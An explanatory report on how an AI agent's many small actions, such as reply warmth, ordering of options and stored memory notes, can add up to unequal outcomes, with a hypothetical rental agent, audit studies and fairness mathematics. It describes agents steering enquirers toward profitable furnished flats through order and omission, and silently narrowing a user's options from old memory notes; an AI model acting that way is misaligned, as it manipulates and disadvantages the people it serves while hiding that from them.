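# How harm and bias build up across an AI agent's many small actions

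## How an outcome can build up without a decision

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools or talking to people, with little step-by-step instruction. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write new text. Companies use them to answer customers, book travel, sort requests and chase paperwork. In doing this work, an agent takes many small actions, which are choices that nobody would call a decision about a person, such as how warmly to phrase a reply, how soon to send it, where to pass a request, which option to list first and what to leave out.

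Most law and auditing concern consequential decisions, which are single rulings on something important, such as a job, a loan or a home. An agent can change a person's outcome, such as whether she gets the flat, the refund or the fair price, without ever making such a decision. The combined effect of its small actions on the outcome, called their cumulative effect, can be large even when each action looks harmless.

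### A rental agent that turns nobody away

In a hypothetical case, a property company uses an AI agent to handle enquiries about rental flats. The agent goes through five steps with each person who writes in.

1. Reply: the agent answers the enquiry, sooner or later, at greater or lesser length.
2. Viewing offered: it proposes a visit, with a fixed time or with a vague invitation to get in touch.
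3. Viewing attended: the person turns up or does not, perhaps after a reminder and directions from the agent.
4. Application invited: the agent sends the form, or mentions that a form exists.
5. Application completed: the person fills it in, with as much help over missing documents as the agent gives.

A human landlord then picks a tenant from the completed applications. The agent has no power to refuse anyone and never does.

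In an invented example, 10,000 people with names common in the majority population and 10,000 people whose names suggest an immigrant background write to the company in one year. Incomes and references are the same in both groups. The company receives 2,000 completed applications from the majority group and 1,550 from the minority group. Landlords accept 40% of the applications from each group, so the majority group gets 800 flats and the minority group gets 620. An auditor who compared the landlords' acceptance rates would find 40% for both groups and see no problem. The difference of 180 flats arose earlier, in the correspondence. A gap of roughly 5% at each of the five steps is enough to produce it, because the gaps multiply.

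A supervisor reading the messages one at a time would be unlikely to catch the problem. The agent writes to one enquirer, "Would Saturday at 11 suit you?" and to another, "Let us know if you would like to arrange a viewing." Both sentences are polite and accurate, and a good human letting clerk might write either. The problem is who tends to get which, and no single message contains that information. The trajectory, meaning the full ordered record of what the agent did in one case, is not much more help. It shows a person who asked about a flat, got courteous answers and stopped writing, so she appears to have lost interest. Nobody looks for losses of this sort, partly because they seem to be the enquirer's own choice.

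A rejection has a date and someone responsible for it, and the person rejected knows it happened, so she can ask for reasons or complain. An enquirer who got the vaguer sentence has no decision to challenge and doesn't know that a warmer version existed.

### Landlords, tested in pairs

Human landlords already behave somewhat like this, and the best evidence comes from matched tests. A matched test compares people who are identical except for one trait, so investigators can attribute a difference in treatment to that trait. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered the method in the 1970s, according to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. In a study the chapter describes, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers in pairs to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships. The testers were similar in age, education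 and dress, and followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Each offer came out of a whole conversation, so the study is closer to the rental agent's case than a test of who gets a job interview would be.

An experiment with emails comes closer still. *Subtle Discrimination in the Rental Housing Market* (Hanson, Hawley and Taylor, 2011) analysed 3,153 pairs of enquiries to landlords advertising on Craigslist in ten US cities. Each landlord received one email under a name common among white Americans and one under a name common among African Americans. Earlier work on the same experiment had counted who got an answer, and this paper compared the wording, length and timing of the answers. One landlord asked "Tremayne Williams" for references, an address and a social security number, but told "Brett Murphy" that the flat was available and that the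 landlord's daughter would show it.

Most landlords used similar language to both names, and requests for references or background checks showed no significant racial difference overall. But landlords were, on balance, more encouraging to the white name. The share who used a greeting only for the white name was about 2.4 percentage points higher than the share who used one only for the other name. The gap was about 2 points for polite phrases and about 1 point for words praising the flat. Landlords also offered the white name a viewing more often. They replied to white names 39 minutes sooner on average, though this difference just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

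Each margin is tiny, but the margin for using any of the positive language was 4.7%, about double the largest margin for a single category. Among landlords who used positive language only with the white name, two thirds did so in more than one category. The small differences therefore tended to occur together, in replies to the same enquirer, rather than at random across landlords. Hanson and colleagues did not follow anyone to a signed lease, and they doubted that every one of these slights hinders a search as much as getting no reply does.

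HUD's own national study, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013), followed more of the process. It reported more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, with trained testers who all posed as well-qualified renters or buyers. The study compared whether testers got an appointment, which units they heard about, and which they saw. Agents rarely denied minority renters an appointment that they gave to white ones, but Black renters heard of 11.4% fewer units than their white partners and saw 4.2% fewer. An investigator who checked only for refusals would have reported equal treatment. The tests stopped before the application stage, so they don't cover the last two steps of the rental example.

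### Three cases that call for different comparisons

The rental example involves unequal treatment of users. Finding it requires comparing users with each other, which the matched test is designed to do.

In a variation on the example, the company earns more on furnished flats, and the agent lists those first for everybody and mentions the cheaper unfurnished ones only if asked. This is steering, which means moving people towards some options and away from others through order, wording or omission. All enquirers pay a little more than they needed to. A matched test would show no gap between groups, because there is none, and the company could truthfully report that its agent treats everyone alike. To find the harm, an investigator has to compare what people got with what they asked for, or with what an agent with no stake would have shown them.

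Housing researchers often use "steering" more narrowly, to mean sending minority buyers to other neighbourhoods. This is a form of unequal treatment, and it can be hard to detect. Turner and colleagues found that real estate agents sometimes showed white buyers neighbourhoods about 17 percentage points whiter than those they showed the Black or Asian buyers in the same paired test. The reverse also happened, though less often, and the average difference across all tests was under 2 points.

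Harm can also grow within one long relationship. For example, a man looks for a flat through the same agent for eight months. In the first week he turns down an expensive flat, and the agent stores a note that he wants something cheap. It uses the note to choose which flats to offer him next, then stores more notes based on his replies. Eventually it stops telling him about flats that he could afford and would like. Detecting this harm means comparing how the agent treated him early on with how it treated him later.

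*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) gives some experimental support for this kind of drift. It reports simulations with six language models, each combined with three designs for long-term memory, on 3,776 decision scenarios from nine areas of social life. Bias grew over time and spread into unrelated areas. A standing instruction to be fair helped only a little, and not for long. Checking for bias whenever the system wrote to memory worked much better. The histories were simulated, and the researchers measured prejudice about social groups, so the study covers only drift that leads to unequal treatment of those groups. It does not cover cases like the man with the budget note, who could be harmed for reasons unrelated to any group he belongs to.

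One agent can do all three things at once. They are worth distinguishing because finding no problem with one is very little evidence about the others.

### Why audits settled on single decisions

Fairness researchers already know about this pattern. In *Help Wanted*, a study of hiring software, Rieke and Bogen (2018) described hiring as "a cumulative series of small decisions" that runs from who sees the advertisement to who gets the offer. They noted that the software of the time rarely automated the decision to hire but often automated rejections, mostly early in the process. *Testing discrimination in practice* applies this description to decision-making in general, and adds that researchers can observe only a few of the steps in a real system and manipulate even fewer.

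Yet auditors mostly went on examining single decision systems. Narayanan (2025), a co-author of the same textbook who has since left the field, gives several reasons in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* A single system with inputs and outputs makes a clean mathematical problem. Lawyers can bring claims under discrimination law, and companies want to avoid liability. Unequal error rates also provoke an immediate moral response. His main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones, and a large body of research followed. Narayanan argues that the definitions of fairness from this research tend to cover only a single decision-making system, and so miss harms that arise around it.

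According to *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), research on agents commonly focuses on one agent's behaviour or on disparities in a fixed output. This focus can mislead even when there is a decision to audit. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), three language models each had a bias score of 0.115 or lower, but a system built from all three scored above 0.13. Another combination was less biased than any of its members, so checking each model separately does not establish how biased the combined system is.

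The best-known measure from work on single decisions is the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate is generally treated as a sign of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2024) give the example of an employer that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 74%, which is below the 80% threshold.

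The 80% rule comes from employment, but the same ratio can be calculated for flats, and the result depends on where the counting starts. In the invented example, landlords accept 40% of completed applications from each group, a ratio of 100%. Among people who enquire, 6.2% of the minority group and 8% of the majority group get a flat, a ratio of 77.5%. The 80% threshold is also coarse. HUD's Black testers were told about 88.6% as many units as their white partners, a statistically significant difference that would still pass.

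The rule is also losing official standing. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC, the US employment regulator, plans to rescind its guidelines on employee selection. Final action is projected for November 2026, and the change would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not change the statute behind them, and the ratio will probably survive as a rule of thumb.

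### The same model in every case

An agent differs from an office full of people in two ways that matter here, and they pull in opposite directions.

The first is repetition. Most of the landlords in the email experiment treated both names alike, so a Black renter who wrote to ten of them would have received equal treatment from most. If one agent answers for all ten, any slight tendency in its model is present in all ten replies and at every later step. Switching to another company's model may not help much. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. They collected 506 situations in which the model's choices differed between groups. When they reran 306 of these on models from two other companies,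 the groups came out in the same order more than 92% of the time.

Each choice looks trivial on its own. Across 20 situations, models playing Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel, such as an online booking instead of a text message, 39.9% of the time, against 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. Alexander and colleagues note that an agent that keeps phoning and texting on a user's behalf could leave her with fewer records when she later needs a refund or an appeal. They write that "individually reasonable decisions could collectively produce disparate outcomes". This claim is tentative, because they deliberately searched for situations that split the groups, the models weren't serving real users, and each choice stood alone. They left the question of whether the disparities accumulate across tasks to future work.

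The second difference, which helps investigators, is that an AI agent's operator can log every message, delay and referral, and can then rerun a stored enquiry with only the name changed. Most of what a human office says is not recorded; Hanson and colleagues chose email because earlier testers had no record of the words that housing agents used in conversation. Nor could a letting clerk answer the same email twice without remembering the first time. But only someone with access to the logs can run this test, and that is rarely the enquirer or an outside auditor. A replay also covers only the agent's half of the exchange. It can show that a different name would have brought a warmer reply, but not whether the person who got the cooler one would otherwise have come to the viewing.

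## How small differences add up, cancel out or cross a threshold

The rental agent's invented shortfall of 180 flats came from five small gaps that multiplied. Small differences can also add up over many similar actions, move someone across a cut-off, or feed back, so that early treatment changes what happens later. Each mechanism follows different arithmetic, which also shows when small differences stay small.

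### Gaps along a chain multiply

A person completes a chain of steps only by passing every one, so her chance of finishing is the product of the pass rates at each step, counted among the people who reach it. In the invented figures below, the pass rate at each step of the rental process is 72.5% for the majority group and 95% of that, or about 68.9%, for the minority group.

| Step | Majority group remaining | Minority group remaining | Ratio |
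|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry sent | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| Reply | 7,250 | 6,888 | 0.95 |
| Viewing offered | 5,256 | 4,744 | 0.90 |
| Viewing attended | 3,811 | 3,267 | 0.86 |
| Application invited | 2,763 | 2,250 | 0.81 |
| Application completed | 2,003 | 1,550 | 0.77 |

The last ratio is 0.95⁵ = 0.774, so the process as a whole fails the four-fifths rule even though every step passes it easily. With a relative pass rate of 0.98 at each step, the product drops below 0.8 after 12 steps, and with 0.99 it does so after 23. An agent that takes many steps therefore has to treat groups more equally at each step than an agent that takes few.

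(The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law, and NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that federal hiring rules dropped them at the end of July.)

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) derives the product rule for a two-stage hiring process and shows how gaps can cancel. In its example, an employer has 100 applicants, 10 of them from a minority group, and interviews 20 people to hire 2. With equal treatment, the expected number of minority hires is 0.2. Tripling the minority group's relative chance at either the interview or the hiring stage raises that number to 0.5. Tripling it at one stage and cutting it to a third at the other returns the number to 0.2. By the same logic, four rental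 steps at 0.95 would leave no overall gap if the fifth favoured the minority group by about 23%.

Late corrections have limits, though. If only one or two minority candidates get through the interview stage, the employer can hire no more than that, however strongly the second stage favors them.

The rule also requires the first stage to be fair among people who are suitable for the final outcome, an assumption that Bower and colleagues themselves call troublesome. The first stage often assesses something else. A candidate can be good at the job but have a poor CV because nobody showed her how to write one. The rental agent might treat all well-written enquiries alike and still lose good tenants who write short messages in a second language. *From Models to Systems* (2024) describes a similar mismatch in recommender systems, where the stage that gathers candidate items may have an entirely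 different goal from the stage that serves them.

A gap can also shrink along the chain without anyone correcting it. Enquirers who persist after two lukewarm replies are probably keener than average, so the minority enquirers who remain may complete their applications at a higher rate than majority enquirers. An auditor who examined only that last step might conclude that the agent favours minority applicants.

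### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

Every step in the rental chain was slightly unfair, but Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair on its own. They mostly use a standard called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. For a yes-or-no outcome, the difference between two people's probabilities of a yes, |p₁ − p₂|, must not exceed a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different they are for the task in question.

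Unfairness can appear when two tasks compete for one slot. Suppose a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for one space on a web page, and the household advertiser wins whenever both bid. Two women are equally suited to the job, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. The household advertiser bids for the first woman with probability 0.6 and for the second with probability 0.2, because the first buys more household goods. The first woman sees the job advert with probability (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2, and the second with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4, even though each advertiser is fair by its own standard. These numbers are invented, but Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two non-trivial tasks and any way of breaking ties, some pair of individually fair bidders produces an unfair result.

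A reply from the rental agent has a similar slot, since it usually makes one main suggestion. If the agent tells people on low incomes about a housing benefit first and leaves the viewing for a later message, they get fewer invitations to view, even if the agent applies the same standard to everyone when it considers viewings. Dwork and Ilvento's general remedy is to pick the task at random and then apply that task's fair rule. This works, but fewer people get a positive result overall.

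Correcting the gap for a whole group can also go wrong. In another of their examples, household advertisers bid heavily for new mothers, so a job advertiser reaches too few women. The job advertiser raises its bids for all women until men and women see its advert equally often. The extra adverts go to women without young children, because the household advertisers still outbid it for the mothers. Mothers still rarely see the job advert, but a check that only compares men with women would miss this.

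*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that fairness "degrades gracefully" when a system applies several fair rules in sequence for the same task. Each step can add only a little unfairness, as long as there is no feedback loop. This guarantee fails when people drop out between steps and later steps compare only those who remain. Two fair steps can then produce any amount of unfairness. Suppose the rental agent invites every suitable enquirer to apply for exactly one flat, but sends majority enquirers to flats with two applicants and minority enquirers to flats with ten. All the applicants are equally good, and each landlord picks one at random. Although everyone is invited and every landlord chooses fairly, a majority enquirer has a 1 in 2 chance of getting a flat and a minority enquirer has a 1 in 10 chance.

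Repetition can also help the people who are worse off. Somebody looking for a flat needs only one success, and Dwork and Ilvento note that two people's chances of at least one success eventually converge as the number of tries increases. In the invented example, a single enquiry leads to a flat for 8% of the majority group and 6.2% of the minority group, a ratio of 0.775. After ten independent enquiries the chances are about 57% and 47%, a ratio of 0.84. After thirty they are 92% and 85%, a ratio of 0.93. The gap in percentage points first widens from 1.8 to 9.3 and then narrows to 6.5, so whether the disparity shrinks depends on the measure. If the same agent answers for every landlord, the enquiries are not independent, and making more of them helps less.

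### Repeated shifts add, depending on the noise

Many small actions are not steps that anyone passes or fails. Over a long search the agent may send a hundred messages, each of which adds a little to the person's goodwill or to what she knows about the market. Assume that the messages count equally, and that one group's average benefit from each is lower by *d* standard deviations, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how much something varies from case to case. After *n* messages the total shortfall is *n* × *d*. Random variation in the total grows as well, but more slowly, because a good message partly offsets a bad one. If *r* is the correlation between the noise in any two messages to the same person, the total has a standard deviation of √(n(1 + (n − 1)r)). Dividing the shortfall by this gives the gap in the total:

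D = d·√(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

The formula is a special case of one that Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, give for combining several hiring tests into one score. With *d* = 0.05, a shift far too small to notice in any one message, it produces these gaps:

| Number of actions | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
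| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

If the noise in each action is independent, a gap of 0.05 in a single action grows to 0.5 over a hundred actions. If the noise is correlated between actions at *r* = 0.25, the gap grows only to about 0.1, and further actions add almost nothing because it can never exceed *d*/√*r*, where *d* is the gap in a single action. Any estimate of a cumulative effect that multiplies a small bias by a large number of messages therefore depends heavily on *r*, which an investigator has to measure from the agent's logs. The correlation is unlikely to be zero, because someone who writes long, friendly messages will tend to get long, friendly answers throughout, whichever group she belongs to.

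The harm remains even when *r* is high, because the total shortfall is still *n* × *d*. The shortfall is only smaller relative to the differences that already exist between people, and this relative size matters most when the outcome depends on how people compare with each other.

Shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. If 60 of the 100 messages favour one group by 0.05 and 40 favour the other by the same amount, with independent noise, the final gap is 0.1, compared with 0.5 if all 100 favoured the same group. Actions that treat everyone alike also dilute a gap, but less than people expect. Combining a test that has a gap of 1.0 with an uncorrelated test that has none gives a gap of 0.71, but Sackett and colleagues find that many of their fellow researchers expect 0.5. Adding a second, third and fourth neutral test reduces the gap to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45.

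### A cut-off magnifies a gap

Suppose the rental agent ranks enquirers by how interested they seem, and follows up only with people who score as high as the top 10% of the majority group. The minority group's scores are half a standard deviation lower on average. The two bell curves still overlap by about 80%, and anybody looking at the averages might call the gap moderate. But the cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations above the majority's average and 1.78 above the minority's, and only about 3.7% of a bell curve lies beyond 1.78. A gap of half a standard deviation has cut the success rate from 10% to 3.7%. (Sackett and colleagues' table has 3.8%.)

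The effect depends on how selective the cut-off is. In Sackett and colleagues' table, with the same gap of 0.5, the minority group's success rate is 20% of the majority's when 1% of the majority succeed, 62% when half succeed, and 98% when 99% succeed. An agent's small biases therefore do the most damage when few people get the good outcome.

The noise correlation can determine whether the result passes the four-fifths rule. A hundred shifts of 0.05 with independent noise produce the gap of 0.5 and the minority group's 3.7% success rate, which fails the rule. With *r* = 0.25, the same shifts produce a gap of about 0.1 and a success rate of about 8.4%, which passes.

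Cut-offs can also lead to different outcomes for two similar people without any bias against a group. *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer, 2022) describes two neighbours arrested on the same day for the same nonviolent offence. Both have recently lost their jobs, which adds two points on a risk scale that Ohio developed for pretrial decisions. One moved house a month later than the other, so only her move falls within the past six months and adds a third point. Two points count as low risk and three as medium, so one woman could go home while the other stayed in custody. Bambauer and colleagues argue that auditors should look for and examine such jumps, but that some are justified because a small change in the facts can be informative. For an agent, the equivalent might be one more stored note that moves somebody from "interested" to "unlikely to rent".

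When few people get over a cut-off, chance alone can make the ratio between two groups' pass rates look alarming. In an example from Sackett and colleagues, 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority group, compete for 30 places. The selection fails the four-fifths rule 24% of the time, even though there is no real difference between the groups. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) also found frequent false alarms in their simulations.

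### Feedback through people and memory

Someone who asks about a flat and gets a cool reply may write a shorter message back. If the agent reads the short message as a lack of interest, its next reply is cooler still. In the simplest model of this loop, the gap in treatment in each round is *g* times the gap in the previous round, plus any new gap *d* that the agent adds. When *g* is below 1, the gap levels off at d/(1 − g). With *d* = 0.05, this is 0.1 if half the old gap carries over (*g* = 0.5) and 0.5 if nine tenths does (*g* = 0.9). When *g* is 1 or above, the gap never levels off. If the agent is unfair only in the first round and *g* is 0.9, the gap halves within seven rounds. Whether an early slight fades or ruins a flat search therefore depends on *g*, which almost nobody has measured for a real agent.

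A loop can also run through the agent's stored memory, and there is some experimental evidence for this. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* ran 100 turns of conversation for each pairing of a model with a memory design, and tested for bias at the start and after every 20 turns. In these matched tests, the agent scored people from 0 to 100. It could read its memory during a test but not write to it, so the tests did not change the memory.

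The conversations consisted of exam questions. The researchers planted the bias by having another language model rewrite 10%, 20% or 30% of them so that the user revealed a prejudice in passing. The user might complain about an older colleague who could not learn new software, or present a stereotype as a well-known statistic. The study therefore shows that an agent can absorb prejudice from its users and later apply it to other people. It is much weaker evidence that an agent with ordinary users would drift by itself. The paper plots a comparison without planted text but doesn't report the numbers.

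The amount of drift varied widely by model and memory design. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash stayed nearly flat at high rates of planted bias, while DeepSeek-V3.1 drifted more. With 30% of the questions altered, the spread between groups in DeepSeek's scores (the standard deviation, averaged over nine areas of social life) rose by 5.65 points over 80 turns with one memory design, but by only 2.31 and 1.72 with the other two. For comparison, before any conversation, it gave white people an average of 51 and Black people 39 in scenarios about salaries, where the spread across all four racial groups was about 7 points. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, drifted less than the larger open models, which the researchers attribute to its weaker ability to pick up cues from context.

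They also planted one kind of prejudice at a time and looked for changes in the other biases. Bias rose in 70% of these comparisons, but about half would rise if the changes were pure noise. Planting prejudice about age often reduced the other biases, perhaps because it led the model to judge everyone by efficiency.

### When several agents decide together

Agents increasingly work in groups, and their influence on each other can also create a gap. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* had groups of three different language models judge credit risk from German bank records, or guess from census-type records whether somebody earned more than $50,000. Each model saw the others' answers and revised its own until all three agreed or five rounds had passed. The researchers measured bias in several ways, including the difference in accuracy between men and women.

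The system mentioned earlier that was more biased than any of its members was tested on the income task, which used only 488 people's records. Its accuracy gap was about 0.02 larger than theirs, and some of that difference may be due to chance.

Across all 20 systems, discussion usually reduced bias slightly. The median system was about 3% less biased than a single member on the income data and 8% less biased on the credit data. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, bias rose by at least 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled.

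### The argument over promotion

The longest-running debate about accumulation concerns women's careers. In 1996 Martell, Lane and Emrich published a simulation of a company with eight levels, in which small gender biases in performance ratings alone produced a large gap between men and women at the top. *Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) built on that model. Its simulated employees work on projects that each have a 50% chance of success, and the company promotes those with the best reputations. Men and women are equally able and join in equal numbers. On average, men gain about 3% more credit than women for a success and lose about 3% less for a failure. The model also includes other known biases, such as giving women fewer career-making projects.

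Men came to dominate the upper levels. The most frequent biases mattered most, even though each instance had a minimal effect. Career-making projects counted three times as much as ordinary ones, but they were too rare to change the balance at every level. The women who did reach the top had better records than the men there. An auditor could look for the same sign in an agent's logs. If the minority applicants who get through are consistently stronger than the majority applicants who do, an earlier step may have been harder on them.

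Other simulations, in *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), found that rating bias had a strong effect but did not explain everything. Even a 5% level of bias left more women in the upper ranks than the 17% the researchers were trying to reproduce. But causes reinforced each other. A division between line and staff jobs reduced women to 25–30% of chief executives by itself, and to 5–10% when combined with the 5% bias.

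Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) repeated the 1996 simulation in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* and found that its result depends on special conditions. The gap takes decades of ordinary promotion rounds to develop. The difference in average ratings has to stay constant, men's and women's ratings have to vary equally, and people have to leave at random and at a low, steady rate. Bias had less effect when performance had more influence on who left. Meldgin and colleagues suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might help women more than programmes to reduce bias in ratings.

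They also found that a difference in how widely ratings vary can matter more than a difference in their average. If two groups have the same average score but one group's scores are spread 20% more widely, a cut-off that 10% of that group pass will admit only about 6% of the other. An agent whose treatment of one group is more erratic could therefore produce unequal outcomes even if it treats both groups the same on average.

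The sceptics are right that small effects don't always accumulate. The promotion simulations all assume a bias that persists in the same direction. In practice, a manager who underrates somebody moves on, and a tenant who gets a vague answer writes again or phones the office. Many small effects must disappear this way, so anyone who claims that a particular effect accumulates needs to show that it does.

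An AI agent meets some of Meldgin and colleagues' conditions better than a company does, and others worse. Its bias is more likely to stay constant, because the same model handles every case until the operator changes it, whereas an employee has many managers over a career. It meets the condition about the number of rounds less well. The agent may handle thousands of enquiries in a week, but each enquirer goes through only five steps, and bias towards one enquirer doesn't add to bias towards another unless the agent's memory carries it over. The condition that people leave at random isn't met at all, since in the rental case people leave because of how the agent treated them.

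## Choosing the outcome and listing the small actions that lead to it

Whether small effects add up depends on facts about a particular agent, such as how many steps a case has and who drops out along the way. Before opening the logs to measure those facts, an investigator has to choose the outcome she wants to protect, and then list the agent's choices that could affect it. She needs to choose the outcome first because a busy agent's messages to any two groups of people differ in dozens of ways. If she starts with the messages, she will find a difference and then look for a reason to care about it.

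### An outcome that matters to the person

For the rental agent, a suitable outcome is that the enquirer signs a lease within 90 days (an invented figure) on a flat that meets the needs she stated. Enquirers want this, the company records it, and the agent can influence it. The investigator should measure it across everyone who wrote in, including those who stopped replying.

A company is more likely to have figures for closed conversations or accepted offers, and these can mislead. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 2,500 simulated customer complaints. Another language model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on whether the customer got considerate treatment, a fair process and a fair remedy. In the retail cases, customers accepted Qwen3-32B's resolutions 94% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 86% of the time, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro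 had the higher average score, 3.68 to 3.30. A shop that tracked only acceptance would have chosen Qwen3-32B, even though it treated customers worse and offered them about 63% more compensation.

Steering needs a different measure, because everyone may sign a lease and still pay too much. *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built to study AI agents buying from other AI agents, has one that transfers well. A customer's benefit from a purchase is

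U = V × F − P

where V is what it is worth to her to have her needs met, F is 1 if the purchase includes everything she required and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. Suppose a flat that meets an enquirer's needs is worth £1,400 a month to her. The agent leads her to a furnished one at £1,200, when an unfurnished one at £1,000 would also have met her needs. Her benefit is £200 a month instead of £400. Nobody knows V for a real person, but it cancels out when both flats meet her needs, so the investigator requires only the prices and a record of what she asked for. The all-or-nothing F is crude for housing, since a flat without the lift she wanted is still somewhere to live.

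For harm that grows within one long relationship, the investigator can calculate the same benefit month by month for the same person.

Leases may be too rare to measure reliably. At the success rates in the invented example, a smaller company with 500 enquirers from each group would expect 40 leases for the majority group and 31 for the minority group. That gap is only 1.1 standard errors (a standard error is the size of a typical chance difference), and investigators usually want a gap of about two. The company would expect about 100 and 78 completed applications, a gap of 1.9 standard errors. It could watch applications as an early signal while keeping the lease as the outcome it cares about.

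### Whom to compare, and which differences are legitimate

The groups usually come from discrimination law, which covers traits such as race, sex and disability. A letting company doesn't record most of these, so the investigator has to use stand-ins such as names or the language of the message. An agent may also react to features that no law lists, such as spelling, message length or dialect, which often correlate with group membership.

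Comparing many groups at once makes large gaps more likely by chance. For their atlas of everyday bias, Alexander and colleagues defined the gap as the highest rate at which any group chose an action minus the lowest. If six groups of 20 had no real preference between two actions, the average gap would still be about 28 percentage points, compared with about 13 for two groups. The researchers therefore tested each gap against simulated chance results. An investigator without thousands of cases is better off picking a few groups and explaining the choice. But very broad groups can hide harm, and a comparison of men with women can miss harm to mothers.

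If the agent steers everybody, the investigator compares the enquirer's interest in a cheap flat that suits her with the company's interest in letting furnished ones, instead of comparing groups.

Some differences in treatment are appropriate. An enquirer who writes in Spanish should get a reply in Spanish, and somebody who asks for step-free access shouldn't get a list of third-floor flats without lifts. A workable test is whether the difference responds to something the person said or the task requires, and leaves them no worse off on the chosen outcome. Replying in Spanish passes this test unless the Spanish replies tend to leave out the viewing times.

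Some cases are still hard to judge, such as when the agent asks employees for three payslips and self-employed people for two years of accounts. The landlord has good reason to check that both can pay the rent, but the accounts take longer to find, and people in one group may be more likely to be self-employed. The investigator should record the difference and check whether a document that is easier to find would show equally well that the applicant can pay.

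Whether a difference seems natural is a poor guide to whether it reflects bias. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 American adults pairs of disparities from their atlas and asked which one more deserved a review for bias. Participants who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. In one disparity, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it fitted how women would behave. Some people dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. It is safer to write down which differences are legitimate before seeing any results, and to involve people from the groups concerned.

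### What developers' rules of conduct cover

Companies that make language models publish rules for how the models should behave, which an investigator can use as a partial standard. The current version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

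The clearest language on steering comes from an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company wrote that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". That version also prohibited steering through selective emphasis, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Developers, the businesses that build products on the model, could change its style and set content preferences, but they could not have it pose as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October text with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. Under these rules, the letting company could probably tell its agent to promote furnished flats, but it could not have the agent call them "the best matches for you" when it had sorted them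 by profit.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow instructions from OpenAI, then developers, then users, even when some people might disagree with the result. In the rental case, the letting company is the developer and the enquirer is the user. Her interest doesn't come first, and she can direct the agent only within limits the company has set. An auditor who holds the agent to the enquirer's interest therefore applies a stricter standard than the agent's maker does, and should say so.

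The Spec also has new guidance on context and memory, which applies to the man whose agent stored a note that he wanted something cheap. OpenAI warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should use what it has learned about a person without generalising too far from it. According to Mowshowitz, it should also work the information in silently or naturally where it can. This makes conversation smoother, but the man would not find out that an old note had shortened his list of flats. The company should log which stored notes the agent used for each reply.

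None of the five values is equal treatment between users, though care and harm minimisation are both relevant to it. A rule about good conduct in one conversation is of limited use against unequal treatment, because the definite and the vague invitation to a viewing would both satisfy it.

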